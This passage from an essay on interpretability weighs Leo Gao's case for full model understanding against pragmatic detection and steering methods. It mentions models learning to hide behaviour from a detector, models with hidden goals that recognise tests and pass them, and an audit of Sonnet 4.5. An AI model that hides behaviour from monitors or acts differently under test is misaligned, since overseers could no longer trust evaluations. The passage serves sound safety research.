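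Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse, readable models at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, like a program repaired by changing settings until it ran. A full explanation would help researchers predict which changes would break the fix. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. One strict test of a label is to replace a feature's real activity with the activity the label predicts, and see whether the model performs as well as before. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

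The two programmes overlap in practice. The Google DeepMind team wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, provided researchers judge it by its results on tasks. Gao also wants researchers to test their progress often. The two sides disagree about how much risk lies in the unexplained part. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that understanding a model could ever settle this, because being certain of the answer to even one question requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. Another replies that partial methods also have a weakness, because a model trained until a detector stops raising alarms may learn to hide the behaviour from the detector.

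Gao's argument is weakest for steering and detection, where simple methods already work on large models and full explanations exist only for very small ones. It is much stronger for hidden goals, because a model that recognises tests can pass them all. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports both sides. A direction taken from two prompts repaired a broken test, but this doesn't show whether the same method will work on a model that recognises tests in some other way.
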